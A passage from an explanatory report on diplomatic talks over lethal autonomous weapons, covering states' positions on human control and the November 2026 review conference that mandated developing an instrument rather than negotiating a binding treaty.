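Russia sees no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions, since IHL already applies in full. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce some of the harm of war. It calls human control important but wants each state to decide its form. Türkiye argues that human control has not become a rule of customary law, because states lack both a consistent practice and a shared belief that the law requires it. The United States likewise denies that human control and judgment are legal standards. These arguments about current law are good reasons not to read a new duty into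 it, but they do not show that states should not create one by treaty.

Türkiye goes further and says that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument. It also wants to protect research, industrial activity and proprietary software. Human Rights Watch called the adopted report "significantly watered down", and Austria told the other members that a few states had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Austria still called the shared understanding no minor feat and wanted the elements to become the basis for treaty negotiations.

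### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November without a binding agreement. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

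Some states objected to a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument, so the conference settled on "develop" as a compromise, as its president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The group of experts now has two years to develop the instrument. It will also recommend the instrument's legal nature, and one option is a binding protocol to the convention, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

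Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate immediately, and pointed out that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. But decisions under the convention still require consensus, so the governments that opposed binding rules in November can block them again in 2028.
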